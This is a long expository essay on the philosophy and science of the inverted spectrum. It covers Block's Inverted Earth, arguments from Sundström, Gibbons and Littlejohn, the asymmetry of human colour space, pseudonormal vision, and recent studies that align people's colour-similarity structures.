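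At first Nonvert is wrong about every colour he sees. He believes, for example, that the sky is blue when it is yellow. But Block thinks that Nonvert's dealings with the new planet gradually come to outweigh his past on the old one. If he arrived at 15, then by 65 he means yellow by "blue", as his neighbours do, and his beliefs about the sky are true. Block supports this with a comparison from Martin Davies. Someone who could recognise Margaret Thatcher on Earth would at first mistake her double on Inverted Earth for her, but his thoughts would eventually be about the double.

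| | On Earth | First day on Inverted Earth | Fifty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the sky | Blue | Yellow | Yellow |
| What Nonvert calls it | "blue" | "blue" | "blue" |
| What he means by "blue" | Blue | Blue | Yellow |
| What his experience represents, according to Block | Blue | Blue, wrongly | Yellow, correctly |
| His quale on looking at the sky | The one that blue things gave him | The same | The same |

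The content changes between the first column and the last, but the quale doesn't. This refutes the view that having a certain quale is the same as representing a certain colour. Representationalism as defined here makes a weaker claim, which allows two experiences with the same quale to differ in content. But Ross shows how to use the story against this claim too. A ripe strawberry on Earth is red, and so is a lime on Inverted Earth. After fifty years, Nonvert's experience of the lime represents red, as his experience of the strawberry once did, but it has the quale he used to get from green things.

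Critics can doubt whether the woman with crossed wires keeps her swapped qualia as she adapts, but Nonvert has nothing to relearn or forget. In *Qualia*, Block (1995) adds a version with identical twins, one of whom received the lenses at birth and grew up on Inverted Earth. When the twins look at their respective skies, their brains could be identical down to the molecules. If qualia depend only on what happens in the brain, the twins have the same qualia, though one represents blue and the other yellow. Invert's and Nonvert's brains can't match in this way, because the state that tomatoes produce in her leads her to say "red", while the same state in him leads him to say "green".

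Block also uses the story against functionalists who include outside objects in functional roles. They might respond by limiting those roles to what happens inside the body and defining an experience of red by beliefs such as that blood is red. Block replies by imagining a person raised in a room where a computer changes the colour of everything every ten seconds or less. Such a person could see colours without lasting beliefs about which things are red. This is a fair objection to definitions that rely on such beliefs, but it does not affect those that rely only on how similar colours look to one another.

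### What the traveller's sky looks like after fifty years

The encyclopedia describes a conflict among three claims, each attractive to many philosophers: the content of experience depends partly on surroundings, qualia are a matter of which colours an experience represents, and perfect physical duplicates have the same qualia. The case of the twins shows why these claims can't all be true. Block gives up the second claim, while Chalmers gives up the first, at least for the content that matters to qualia.

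Others give up the third claim. Bartlett explains in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* that if content depends on the normal environment and qualia depend on content, then moving to a place with a different-coloured sky must eventually change a person's colour qualia. On this view, the sky gradually comes to look yellow to Nonvert without his noticing, although nothing relevant has changed in his brain. Gibbons (2005), in *Qualia*, accepts a similar view about how things seem, whether or not ways of seeming are qualia. At first, Nonvert says that fire hydrants seem red to him, and he is right. Fifty years later he says the same words and is right again, but by then "red" means green, so he is truly saying that they seem green. Gibbons concludes that the way things seem to Nonvert has changed without his noticing.

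Gibbons compares this to friendship. A newcomer to Inverted Earth meets a woman who looks just like his old friend Laverne, and takes her for Laverne. After enough years she really is his friend, her name really is Laverne, and he uses the name for her, though he never noticed the change. The comparison works well for names and beliefs but less well for the look of the sky. In the twenty-fifth year there may be no definite answer to which woman he means by "Laverne", and that need not be puzzling. But if there is no definite answer to whether the sky looks blue or yellow to him, it is hard to understand what his experience is like, and he would certainly deny that anything about it was unclear.

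A representationalist can avoid this by denying that the content of Nonvert's experience shifts. Fred Dretske held that an experience represents whatever evolution gave it the function of indicating. A long stay on another planet doesn't change how Nonvert's visual system evolved, so his experience of the sky still represents blue and is still wrong. *Inverted earth* (2009) discusses a related reply from Tye, who appeals to what an experience would track in optimal conditions, which presumably don't include wearing colour-swapping lenses. Accounts based on evolution face a familiar problem if a duplicate of a person forms by chance, say when lightning strikes a swamp. The duplicate has no evolutionary past, so its experiences would seem to represent nothing, and a representationalist would have to say that tomatoes look no way at all to it.

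Fiona Macpherson objected that even if evolution fixes what Nonvert's experiences represent, his words and beliefs have probably shifted, since they depend on his neighbours. When someone asks him after fifty years how a strawberry looks, he says "red", by which he now means green. But on Dretske's theory his experience still represents it as red, so his report is false, as is nearly every other report he makes about how colours look to him. Ross thinks it implausible that anyone could be so consistently wrong about his present experience. In *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, Bain (2007) finds problems for externalists whether or not they say that the lenses would eventually change the content of experience, but he believes that externalism can overcome them.

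None of these replies appeals to the fact that Nonvert himself would say the sky looks the same, which is the reason most people would give for thinking it does. His word is not decisive, since he cannot compare the two skies side by side and the content of his memories may have shifted too. But it is not obvious why a theory about what his experience represents should count for more.

### Sundström's argument about what people say and believe

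The worry that somebody could always be wrong about how things look to him is the basis of a more general argument. Sundström (2002), in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*, considers two people who belong to one linguistic community and would make the same colour judgements in every situation, both about which things are red and about which things *look* red. He uses a third character, Carl, to show why the second kind of agreement matters. After an operation, tomatoes began to look green to Carl. He trained himself to call them red so that other people would understand him, but unlike Invert, he still tells anyone who asks that they look green to him.

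With Invert and Nonvert as the two people, the argument runs:

1. When Invert and Nonvert use the words "looks red", they say the same thing about how an object looks.
2. What each of them says about how things look is what each believes.
3. So when they look at a tomato, each believes that it looks red.
4. If their qualia differ, then the tomato looks to have one colour to Invert and another to Nonvert.
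5. So if their qualia differ, at least one of them has a false belief about what colour the tomato looks to have.
6. The same goes for nearly everything coloured that they ever see, however carefully they attend to it.
7. Nobody could be so thoroughly wrong about how things look, so their qualia don't differ.

The argument covers any systematic difference, including one in which everything looks slightly brighter to Invert. It also doesn't depend on whether human colours have the right symmetry for a swap.

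Believers in inversion can resist the argument at several points. Against step 1, Chalmers has suggested that "red" in "red experience" might work like "here", which refers to a different place depending on who says it. Sundström replies that people don't treat it that way. If two people on the telephone both say "I saw grass here", nobody concludes that they saw it in the same place, but if both say that grass looks green to them, people readily conclude that it looks the same to both. This shows how people use the words, but that usage may only reflect their assumption that other people's colours are like their own, just as people once used "jade" on the assumption that it was a single mineral.

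Tye's treatment of inversion raises a question about step 2. He writes of "purely phenomenal" judgements that differ between the two people but lead to the same behaviour. On one reading, Invert has two sets of beliefs about how tomatoes look, and only one of them affects what she says. Sundström doubts that anyone has the other set. He imagines these hidden judgements swapping while he stares at a tomato, with everything he would say or do staying the same, and can't see how he would notice. If such judgements make no difference to the person who is supposed to make them, there is little reason to believe they exist.

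Shoemaker and Block reject step 4. Shoemaker can say that the tomato looks red to both people and that their experiences differ only in the appearance properties they represent. Sundström finds this ingenious but objects that it misdescribes Carl. If Carl slowly adjusts until he no longer says that tomatoes look green, then on Shoemaker's account they look red to him again, but their appearance properties still look different from before the operation. So the operation must have changed both the colour and the appearance properties that tomatoes looked to him to have. Yet Carl would have noticed only one change. Shoemaker might reply that a single change in how things looked could have had both effects, in which case Carl had no reason to notice two.

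In support of step 4, Sundström asks the reader to look at something coloured and imagine that what it is like to see it had been different, although it looked to have the same colour. This is hard to imagine, but the reader is a single person with one set of qualia, for whom a change in quale would naturally count as a change in the colour a thing looks to have. It doesn't follow that qualia and the colours things look to have vary together from one person to another, and Block denies that they do. He holds that "looks red" has the same meaning for Invert and Nonvert and is true of the tomato for both, even though their qualia differ, so neither has a false belief. Sundström's argument is therefore a serious problem for anyone who says that tomatoes look green to Invert, but not for Block.

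### Laverne, Shirley and a colour-blind twin

Gibbons makes a similar argument by deriving a contradiction. He supposes that fire hydrants seem to Laverne the way grass seems to Shirley. Both women say that fire hydrants seem red, both mean it, and neither is worse placed than anyone else to know how things seem to her. So fire hydrants seem red to both. He argues that they therefore seem the same to both women in colour, and that the same goes for grass. But grass and fire hydrants don't seem alike to either woman. So fire hydrants don't seem to Laverne the way grass seems to Shirley, which contradicts the supposition.

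Like Sundström's argument, Gibbons's argument is about how things seem, and he allows that qualia might be something else. But he thinks this does little to help people who believe in qualia. They were confident that colours could be swapped in how they seem, and if he is right, they were mistaken. They then can't rely on an almost identical intuition about qualia without independent support. This demand is fair, and intuition alone doesn't meet it, but it has less force if the contradiction doesn't follow.

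Littlejohn argues that a shared world and language don't settle what colour experience represents, because Gibbons's reasoning would also rule out colour-blindness. He describes twin sisters, Amy and Belinda. Belinda can't tell red from green by sight, but their parents make sure that neither girl ever encounters anything red. Both learn to call green things "green". When they are shown a green tile and then warned that the lighting may have been odd, each says that she doesn't know whether it was green, but that it seemed green. Each means what she says and seems to know it. Gibbons's reasoning therefore implies that green things seem the same to both sisters, which contradicts the example's assumption that they don't.

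Sundström could reply that his argument concerns people who would agree in every situation, and Belinda would probably stop agreeing with her sister if someone smuggled a red tile into the house. Littlejohn answers that this makes no difference as long as both sisters mean green by "green". He seems right about the parallel with Gibbons, whose argument relies on what the two women mean and believe. It is less clear that he has answered Sundström, who can say that full agreement is part of his reason for thinking two people mean the same by "looks green".

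Littlejohn explains the error by distinguishing two senses of "seems". How something seems can mean what one would believe about it if one took one's experience at face value, or it can mean what the experience is like. He compares the first sense to recognising a neighbour's Harley-Davidson by its sound. A person can know that it is a Harley even if hearing represents only a certain kind of rumble, not who made the engine. In the same way, a tile can seem red to Invert in the first sense because she has learned to recognise red things by how they look to her, whatever that look is. This does not show what her experience is like, which is what people have in mind when they suppose that colours are swapped.

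Littlejohn wants to keep representationalism available, so he assumes that a difference in the second sense brings a difference in content. He accepts that one of the two people may then misperceive colours, which brings him back to Tye's reply and its drawback. Block can use the same distinction and avoid that drawback by denying that what an experience is like is a matter of what it represents.

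## Whether a swap could go unnoticed, given the shape of colour space

Block's answer to Sundström requires two people who agree about every colour and still have different qualia. Premise 4 of the opening argument is about such people too, but it doesn't show that any swap of human colours could go unnoticed. People compare and classify colours as well as naming them. They say that orange lies between red and yellow, that a lemon is lighter than a blueberry and that navy is a kind of blue. People would eventually notice a swap that changed these judgements.

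### What a hidden swap has to preserve

Suppose that when Invert looks at something of colour x, she has the quale that Nonvert gets from things of colour f(x). In Locke's example, f(blue) is yellow. The swap can stay hidden only if f meets four conditions:

- It sends different colours to different colours and leaves none out.
- Any two colours x and y are exactly as alike as f(x) and f(y).
- x is lighter than y exactly when f(x) is lighter than f(y).
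- x and y belong to one category, such as blue, exactly when f(x) and f(y) do, and x looks like a mixture exactly when f(x) does.

The mapping f that leaves every colour unchanged meets all four conditions. Any other f that meets them is a symmetry of colour space, much as a half turn is a symmetry of a playing card.

The condition about mixtures arises because orange looks both reddish and yellowish, whereas one shade of red looks neither yellowish nor bluish. Yellow, green and blue also have pure shades, and vision scientists call these four the unique hues. Palmer's *Consciousness and Isomorphism* shows how much they restrict which swaps could go unnoticed. If only similarity counted, Invert could have Newton's colour circle turned through any angle, or reflected across any line through its centre, and nobody would know. One reflection reverses the rainbow, so that red things look purple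 to her. She would rank similarities as everyone does, but she would say that purple is pure and red is a mixture. Palmer finds that only eight turns and reflections, including the full turn that changes nothing, map every unique hue to a unique hue.

If red, yellow, green and blue are placed in that order at the corners of a square, red can move to any of the four corners. Yellow must then go to one of the two corners next to red's new corner, which fixes the other two hues, so the number is 4 × 2 = 8.

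The equal spacing of red, yellow, green and blue is an assumption, though. The Munsell system places red, yellow, green, blue and purple at equal steps around its hue circle. Red to yellow, yellow to green and green to blue are therefore one step each, but blue to red is two, because purple comes between them. Red to green and yellow to blue are also two steps. At full saturation, yellow is lighter than red, green and blue.

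| Change | How red, yellow, green and blue things look, in that order | Keeps Munsell's steps? | Do yellow things still look lightest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Red, yellow, green, blue | Yes | Yes |
| Quarter turn | Yellow, green, blue, red | No | No |
| Half turn | Green, blue, red, yellow | No | No |
| Three-quarter turn | Blue, red, yellow, green | No | No |
| Red with green | Green, yellow, red, blue | No | Yes |
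| Yellow with blue | Red, blue, green, yellow | No | No |
| Red with yellow, green with blue | Yellow, red, blue, green | No | No |
| Red with blue, yellow with green | Blue, green, yellow, red | Yes | No |

Munsell's steps leave only the first and last rows, and lightness removes the last.

Another standard chart, the Natural Color System, does space the four unique hues evenly, because it arranges the other hues by how much of each unique hue they seem to contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that exactly one chart is the real colour space. But a swap stays hidden only if no comparison people can make would reveal it, so the symmetry of one chart does little to show that a swap could go unnoticed if another chart records a difference that people can see.

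### Lemons, blueberries and brown

Locke's example of the violet and the marigold fails the lightness test. A man who had the two ideas exchanged but was otherwise normal would say that the most vivid blues are lighter than the most vivid yellows. Exchanging the hues and leaving lightness alone does not repair the example. A violet would then look as dark to him as it does to other people, but yellow in hue, and dark yellow is brown. No brown is as vivid as a good blue, so he would disagree with other people about how vivid violets are.

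Bernard Harrison first raised this kind of problem in 1967, and the philosopher C. L. Hardin has since emphasised it. According to Ross's summary, Hardin argues that human colour space is irregular, so Invert would reveal the swap by finding a blueberry lighter than a lemon.

Counting distinguishable shades leads to the same result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are more distinguishable steps between blue and red than between yellow and green. Suppose there are 20 between blue and red and 12 between yellow and green. A half turn would map the 20 steps onto the 12, so some purples that Nonvert can tell apart would look identical to Invert, and sorting a box of purple wools would expose her. Exchanging only red and green avoids this mismatch but creates another, because it puts the range from blue to red in place of the range from blue to green. On Munsell's circle,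 blue is two steps from red but only one from green.

Palmer thinks that lightness leaves three candidates, which he describes as approximate symmetries:

- red trades places with green;
- yellow trades places with blue, and black with white;
- all three pairs trade places.

The second and third candidates reverse the lightness condition by swapping light and dark. When Invert looks at a lemon, she has the quale Nonvert gets from something dark. But she learned the word "light" from things like snow, which gives her the quale Nonvert gets from coal, so she calls the lemon light, like everyone else.

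Palmer considers the red–green exchange by far the most plausible. Justin Broackes disagrees, arguing that vivid red and vivid green differ enough in lightness to reveal the exchange, so black and white would have to be swapped in this case too, and that any swap of black and white would be detectable. Ross remarks that Palmer seems to dismiss the worry about black and white but gives very little reason for doing so.

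Colour words may also count against all three of Palmer's candidate swaps. English has eleven basic colour words, meaning common words used mainly for colours and not for substances. Six of them name black, white and the four unique hues. The other five name mixtures, but Berlin and Kay studied many languages and found no basic word for some mixtures that seem just as good, such as blue-green, yellow-green, light green and dark red. The next table shows where each swap would send four of the mixtures that do have basic words.

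| Colour | Mixture of | Red–green exchange | Yellow–blue and black–white exchange | All three exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Red and yellow | Yellow-green | Purple | Blue-green |
| Purple | Red and blue | Blue-green | Orange | Yellow-green |
| Pink | Red and white | Light green | Dark red | Dark green |
| Brown | Yellow and black | Brown | Light blue | Light blue |

If Invert had red and green exchanged, orange things would give her the quale that Nonvert gets from yellow-green things. She should find it odd that people have a basic word for orange but none for yellow-green, which looks to her the way orange looks to him. The middle candidate fits colour vocabulary best, especially in Russian, where light blue has its own basic word and only pink lacks a named partner.

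Palmer isn't sure that the shape of colour space would make a swap show in people's behaviour. Someone who had used "orange" and "purple" since childhood might find these categories natural, whatever the colours looked like to her. The same doubt applies to pink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pale bluish red differs in kind from vivid bluish red, whereas pale greenish yellow still looks much like vivid greenish yellow. But having a separate word for pink may exaggerate the contrast.

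People also call red warm and blue cool. If they do so because fire is warm, Invert would learn to call red warm too. Her swap would be detectable only if there were an unlearned link between the quale and warmth, and Hardin thinks there may be one. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), a reply to Palmer, argues more generally that the nature of colour experience depends on relations outside colour space as well as within it. A hidden swap would have to preserve all of those relations too.

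Lightness and the number of distinguishable shades are better evidence than pink or warmth, because it is hard to see how learning English could produce them. *The inverted spectrum*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, reports wide acceptance that at least one human sense, usually taken to be colour vision, has an axis of symmetry. Colour seems to be only roughly symmetrical, though. Rough symmetry could hide a swap from casual observers, since people with normal eyesight already disagree about borderline shades, but it would not make the swap strictly undetectable.

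### Creatures with more regular colours

Shoemaker and Block reply that the shape of human colour space doesn't matter much for their purposes. Shoemaker points out that people know from photographs and films what it would be like to see only black, white and shades of grey. If the greys run in even steps from 0 for black to 10 for white, the rule f(x) = 10 − x reverses them and keeps every distance the same. Greys 2 and 5, for instance, become 8 and 5, still three steps apart. Broackes's argument about black and white is aimed at this example too.

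Block imagines people very like us who find it as natural to name light green as to name pink, and he suggests that genetic engineers might produce them. If an undetectable inversion is possible for these people, functionalism is false of them. Block thinks a functionalist can hardly say that our experiences are functional states but theirs are not. The course handout *inversion impossible* adds that their symmetrical sense needn't be colour vision, because an inversion in any sense would raise the same problems.

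This is a good reply in defence of an argument about what experiences are in general, but it doesn't help someone who wonders whether her neighbour's red is her green, since neither of them is such a creature. Chalmers's version has the same limitation. The forum post *inverting qualia with group theory* reports his suggestion that the red–green axis might be swapped with the yellow–blue one. Swapping red with yellow and green with blue gives the seventh row of the first table, which fails both tests for human beings. Chalmers offers it as a logical possibility and also appeals to aliens whose colour systems are more symmetrical.

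Hardin is doubtful about such creatures. Ross suggests that Hardin may regard the exercise as ignorant speculation, or may only want colour science to constrain what philosophers call possible. Ross finds the first attitude too dismissive, because scientists can't yet say what makes an experience feel as it does, and thinking about possibilities may help turn that question into one they can study.

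A more radical objection is that no creature could have a symmetrical colour space. In *Color and the Inverted Spectrum*, Kalderon and Hilbert (2000) argue that any possible version of the inverted spectrum argument is unsound, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their claim that "every possible quality space must be asymmetrical". They hold that what a colour experience is like is a matter of its content, which depends on its conceptual role. This kind of theory gives the claim some support, because two colours in a symmetrical space could have exactly the same role, and if only role distinguished colours, they would be one colour.

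That conclusion seems too strong. Each end of a plain stick is related to the rest of the stick in the same way, yet the stick still has two ends. Kalderon and Hilbert could answer that the ends of a stick are in different places, whereas colours have no place except among other colours. But believers in qualia deny this, so they have no reason to accept it unless they already accept the theory.

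Even a proof that every colour space is asymmetrical would rule out only swaps, in which Invert and Nonvert have the same qualia but attach them to different things. Palmer points out that two people could instead have entirely different qualia that are related to one another in the same way, much as the same map of an asymmetrical coastline can be printed in brown ink or in black. His example is a person whose colours are all duller than other people's but who is more sensitive to small differences, so she distinguishes as many shades as they do. Behaviour could not reveal such differences, a limit that Palmer calls the isomorphism constraint.

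Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, replies that nobody can coherently specify two different sets of experiences with all the same relations among their members. This is a serious objection to wholly alien colours, for which people have no words or examples. It is less convincing against Palmer's duller colours, since anyone who has compared a faded poster with a fresh one has some idea of the difference.

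### Exchanged pigments

The best-known candidate for an actual swap in human beings is a condition called pseudonormal vision. Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal Vision*, explains it with a simple model of the eye's three types of cone, which she labels R, G and B. Each type normally contains its own light-sensitive pigment. If r, g and b are the average responses of the three types in some area of the eye, two channels carry comparisons of them to the brain:

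C₁ = r − g

C₂ = r + g − b

A thing looks reddish when C₁ is positive, greenish when it is negative and neither when it is zero. C₂ works the same way for yellow and blue.

One inherited condition puts the G pigment into the R-cones, and another puts the R pigment into the G-cones. Either alone causes red–green blindness. According to a widely accepted model of how people inherit these conditions, one person could have both, and the two pigments would then be swapped. Suppose a light gets a response of 60 from the R pigment and 40 from the G pigment, and b is 30.

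| Inherited condition | r | g | C₁ | C₂ | Red or green in the colour seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 40 | 20 | 70 | Reddish |
| G pigment in R-cones | 40 | 40 | 0 | 50 | Neither |
| R pigment in G-cones | 60 | 60 | 0 | 90 | Neither |
| Both | 40 | 60 | −20 | 70 | Greenish |

Somebody with both conditions would tell tomatoes from cucumbers as well as anyone and would learn to call tomatoes red. Thomas Piantanida suggested in 1974 that such people exist, and put their number at about 14 men in 10,000. His suggestion now seems unlikely, and nobody has ever identified such a person. Palmer thinks that they should exist and that none are on record because they would be hard to detect. In a 1999 reply to Nida-Rümelin, Ross says only that visual science allows for such people.

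Nida-Rümelin's argument doesn't depend on finding any pseudonormal people. She proposes that a philosophical theory should not treat a hypothesis that colour scientists take seriously as incoherent, unstatable or false without strong reasons. Some followers of Wittgenstein hold that tomatoes look red to a person if the ordinary rules for using "looks red" allow us to say so, and those rules don't require anyone to examine her eyes. These philosophers would have to say that tomatoes look red to pseudonormal people, although the scientists' theory predicts that tomatoes look green to them. They could answer that scientists use "looks red" in a special sense. Nida-Rümelin thinks it quite obvious that scientists use the phrase in the ordinary way, though she leaves the full argument for later.

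Nida-Rümelin makes a similar point against functionalists who call an inversion without functional differences incoherent. Red and green may have different unlearned effects on people's emotions or other senses. If they do, careful experiments could identify pseudonormal people; otherwise, only an examination of the retina could. She says researchers have to find out which is true, so no analysis of what "seeing red" means can settle it in advance.

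An opponent might classify cones by the light they respond to. An R-cone with the G pigment would then count as a G-cone, and the theory would no longer predict a swap. Nida-Rümelin replies that a tomato would still put the brain in the state that goes with green in other people, and that the brain cannot detect which pigment caused that state. This reply is persuasive as long as the wiring behind the cones stays the same when the pigments are swapped. If the visual system instead set up its wiring during development according to how each cone responds, the wiring might be swapped too, and tomatoes would look normal.

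Ross objects to a different step. In *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion* (1999), he notes that much of Nida-Rümelin's case depends on vision scientists describing the condition as a spectrum inversion. Biology supports the exchange of pigments, but he thinks that inferring exchanged experiences also requires assuming that what an experience is like depends only on what is inside the perceiver. *An externalist approach to understanding color experience* (1999) raises the same objection to Palmer. If the tomato's surface helps to determine what seeing it is like, a pseudonormal person's unusual brain state might be another way of having the usual experience. Nida-Rümelin answers that colour science itself assumes that experience depends only on what is inside the perceiver. Ross denies this because he thinks scientists don't yet know enough about what colour experiences are like to have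 tested that assumption.

Palmer imagines a drug, "invertacillin", that exchanges the pigments in two types of cone without affecting memory or language. If volunteers took it and reported that blood had turned green, this would be good evidence that exchanging the pigments changes how things look, at least at first. Researchers could then search for people born with the pigments exchanged, and infer that red and green are reversed for them relative to people who are otherwise like them. Palmer admits that the inference holds only if researchers have accounted for every other relevant biological difference, and he thinks the chances of completing such a programme are vanishingly small.

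### How asymmetry affects the charge of emptiness

Critics of the inverted spectrum sometimes say both that human colours are too lopsided for a hidden swap and that talk of swapped colours is meaningless. These criticisms are hard to reconcile. If exchanging yellow and blue would make Invert call blueberries lighter than lemons, then we can test whether her colours are exchanged in this way by asking her which fruit is lighter. The claim is therefore meaningful even by a verificationist's standard, and most people's answers would refute it in their own case. Premise 4 doesn't apply to it, because this inversion would change how a person uses words.

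Detecting a red–green swap would take a subtler test, such as counting the shades someone can distinguish between blue and red and between blue and green. No one has been found with such a swap, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has one, because ordinary colour-blindness tests check whether people can tell red from green, which Invert can do.

If no exchange of human colours meets all four conditions, an undetectable swap between two otherwise normal people is impossible, but the idea of one still makes sense. To work out what Invert would say about the lemon, Hardin had to understand the supposition that it looks to her the way a blueberry looks to Nonvert.

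Someone who thinks that only the relations between colours matter could say that Hardin's result shows only that Invert's colours are unusually related to one another. But asymmetry also lets such a person compare one person's colours with another's. With four evenly spaced hues, there were several equally good ways to match them. If two people's colours form the same lopsided solid, only one matching preserves all the relations, and it pairs the quale one person gets from tomatoes with the quale the other gets from them. Researchers can measure whether real people's colours match in this way. The charge of emptiness then applies only to differences that leave even this matching intact, such as Palmer's duller colours.

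## What measurements show about whether people's colour experiences match

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) matched 93 colours between groups of people in whichever way best preserved the relations between the colours. Researchers more often compare people's ratings of the same pairs of samples, assuming that different people's experiences of a red sample, for example, correspond to each other. Kawakita and colleagues did not assume this, so one group's reds could in principle have corresponded to another group's greens.

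### Ratings of 93 colours

Participants did the experiment online, on their own screens. They saw two coloured discs on a grey background for a quarter of a second, then rated the pair from 0 (most similar) to 7 (most different). The 93 colours form 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself. Nobody rated more than 162 of these pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings of many people.

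After excluding careless respondents, the study had 426 participants with typical colour vision. Another 257 described themselves as colour-blind, and their results on a version of the Ishihara test, in which people look for numbers among coloured dots, supported this. Most of them probably had trouble telling red from green.

The researchers drew two separate groups of 128 people at random. For each group, a computer program arranged the 93 colours as points, so that the distance between any two points came as close as possible to the group's ratings of that pair. The program then matched one arrangement with the other, using only the distances within each. The method, called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for the matching Γ that minimises

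Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where the sum runs over all values of i, j, k and l. Here i and j are colours in group 1's arrangement, and Dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Similarly, k and l are colours in group 2's arrangement, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between them. Γ is a table of weights, in which Γᵢₖ says how strongly the matching links colour i with colour k. Every colour has a total weight of 1/93 to share out. Linking i with k and j with l adds little to the sum if i and j are about as far apart as k and l.

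Suppose there are only three colours. Group 1 puts red and orange 2 apart, red and blue 5 apart, and orange and blue 7 apart. For group 2, the same distances are 1, 5 and 6. There are six ways to match the colours one to one:

| Group 1's red, orange and blue go with group 2's | Squared differences for red–orange, red–blue and orange–blue | Sum to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Red, orange, blue | 1 + 0 + 1 | 0.44 |
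| Orange, red, blue | 1 + 1 + 4 | 1.33 |
| Red, blue, orange | 9 + 16 + 1 | 5.78 |
| Orange, blue, red | 16 + 16 + 4 | 8.00 |
| Blue, red, orange | 9 + 1 + 36 | 10.22 |
| Blue, orange, red | 16 + 0 + 36 | 11.56 |

Each value in the last column is 2/9 of the total beside it, because every pair counts twice and each link has a weight of 1/3. The top row has the lowest total, so the method matches red with red without using colour names.

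If red things looked to group 3 as blue things look to group 1, and vice versa, group 3 would rate red and orange 7 apart, red and blue 5, and orange and blue 2. Matching group 3's red with group 1's blue would bring the sum to zero, so the method would detect the swap. But it can detect only swaps that change people's ratings. An undetectable inversion, by definition, changes none of them, so if Invert and Nonvert differed only in that way, the method would match her red with his red and show a perfect fit.

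With 93 colours, there are too many matchings to try them all. The program searched 200 times from random starting points, and the researchers kept the matching with the lowest sum. Only then did they check which colours it had paired. They did this for 20 random pairs of groups, with these average results:

| Groups compared | Same colour is the best match | Same colour is among the best three | Same colour is among the best five |
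|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Matching a red with the shade next to it counts as a failure in the "best match" column, so the 51 per cent figure understates how close the matches were. The typical groups' results also support the view that human colour space is asymmetrical. If it were perfectly symmetrical, several matchings would have had equally low sums, and the program would often have chosen the wrong one.

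Typical and colour-blind groups didn't match, even though their ratings were similar overall. In the pair the researchers describe in detail, the correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two typical groups. The mismatch probably comes from the reds and greens, which lay close together for the colour-blind group. The colour-blind participants also used a slightly different rating scale, but that seems unlikely to have moved reds next to greens.

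All the participants were native English speakers, and the colour-blind ones had presumably heard all their lives that red and green are very different colours. Their ratings still put red and green close together, as Jameson and Hurvich's dichromats did in 1978 when they arranged samples by appearance. So the ratings seem to reflect how samples look, not just what people have learned to say about them.

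### What an average can hide

Each of these structures describes a group, not an individual. Suppose half of all people rate a certain red and a certain purple 2 apart and the other half rate them 6 apart. Any large random group will average about 4, so two such groups will match very well, although nobody in either would give a rating of 4. Rare inversions could also go unnoticed. If 14 men in 10,000 had red and green swapped, as Piantanida once estimated, most groups of 128 people would contain no such man, and one such man would barely affect the average.

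The researchers acknowledge this limit. Masafumi Oizumi, one of the study's leaders, said in a University of Tokyo press release that they "could not say anything about individual differences". The researchers estimated that a reliable structure for one person would take more than 4,000 ratings, or nearly eight hours' work at the pace of the online experiment.

In February 2026, Togashi and colleagues, including Oizumi, released a preprint called *Robust individual alignment of color qualia structures*. It reports that the structures of individuals can be aligned too, and it works towards classifying people whose colour experiences diverge. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) cite it in reviewing this line of research in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, and say that long-standing models of colour space have turned out to hold for most people.

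Two structures can align well and still differ. Zimnicki and Rogers collected similarity judgements of 58 colours, shown three at a time, and built a separate three-dimensional arrangement of the colours for each participant. A participant's own arrangement predicted her remaining judgements better than other people's arrangements did, and better than a standard colour space with the same three coordinates that Steels and Belpaeme gave their simulated agents. Participants also formed two clusters. In one, colours fell into more distinct categories, while in the other they shaded into each other more continuously. Random groups drawn from both clusters would match each other well, as in the example of red and purple.

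It doesn't follow that colours look different to the two clusters. Two people who see the samples the same way might still rate their similarity differently, because one gives more weight to whether the samples have the same name. Kawakita and colleagues grant that similarity ratings can reflect knowledge about colours as well as how they look. This is also a reason to be cautious about their conjecture that people whose structures don't match must have different experiences. The conjecture may be true of the structures of experience themselves, but researchers measure people's judgements.

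### Which light looks pure green

Some differences between people are easier to interpret, such as their disagreement over which light looks purely green, without a trace of blue or yellow. Leo Hurvich and colleagues tested 50 people in 1968. *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation* gives the results as Ned Block tabulated them:

| Wavelength that looked pure green, in nanometres | Number of people |
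|---|---|
| 490 | 5 |
| 500 | 11 |
| 503 | 15 |
| 507 | 12 |
| 513 | 5 |
| 517 | 2 |

In this part of the spectrum, shorter wavelengths look bluer and longer ones look yellower. A light of 503 nanometres looked pure green to 15 people. It should have looked slightly yellow to the 16 whose pure green was at a shorter wavelength, and slightly blue to the 19 whose pure green was at a longer one. Whichever light we choose, at least 35 of the 50 people would say it isn't pure green.

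Other measurements, which the same paper takes from Kuehni, vary even more. Pure green ranges from 490 to 555 nanometres, pure blue from 458 to 495 and pure yellow from 544 to 594. The green and blue ranges overlap, so the same wavelength could look pure green to one person and pure blue to another.

Differences in how people understand the word "pure" might explain some of this, but they are unlikely to explain why one person finds a light purely green and another finds the same light purely blue. It is much more likely that the light looks different to them. If so, Malebranche was right to doubt that many people have exactly the same colour sensations. Premise 4 of the argument for emptiness doesn't apply to this kind of difference, because people can discover it by asking each other which light looks pure green. Calibration rarely reveals it, since everyone calls a lime "green" and it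 rarely matters in conversation whether the lime is slightly bluish.

Block used such shifts to argue against representationalism without assuming that a complete inversion is possible. In his example, two people with normal vision look at the same sample, which looks pure green to one and bluish green to the other. Neither seems to misperceive it, since there is no good reason to treat one person's eyes as the standard. If both experiences represent the sample's colour correctly, they have the same content but different qualia.

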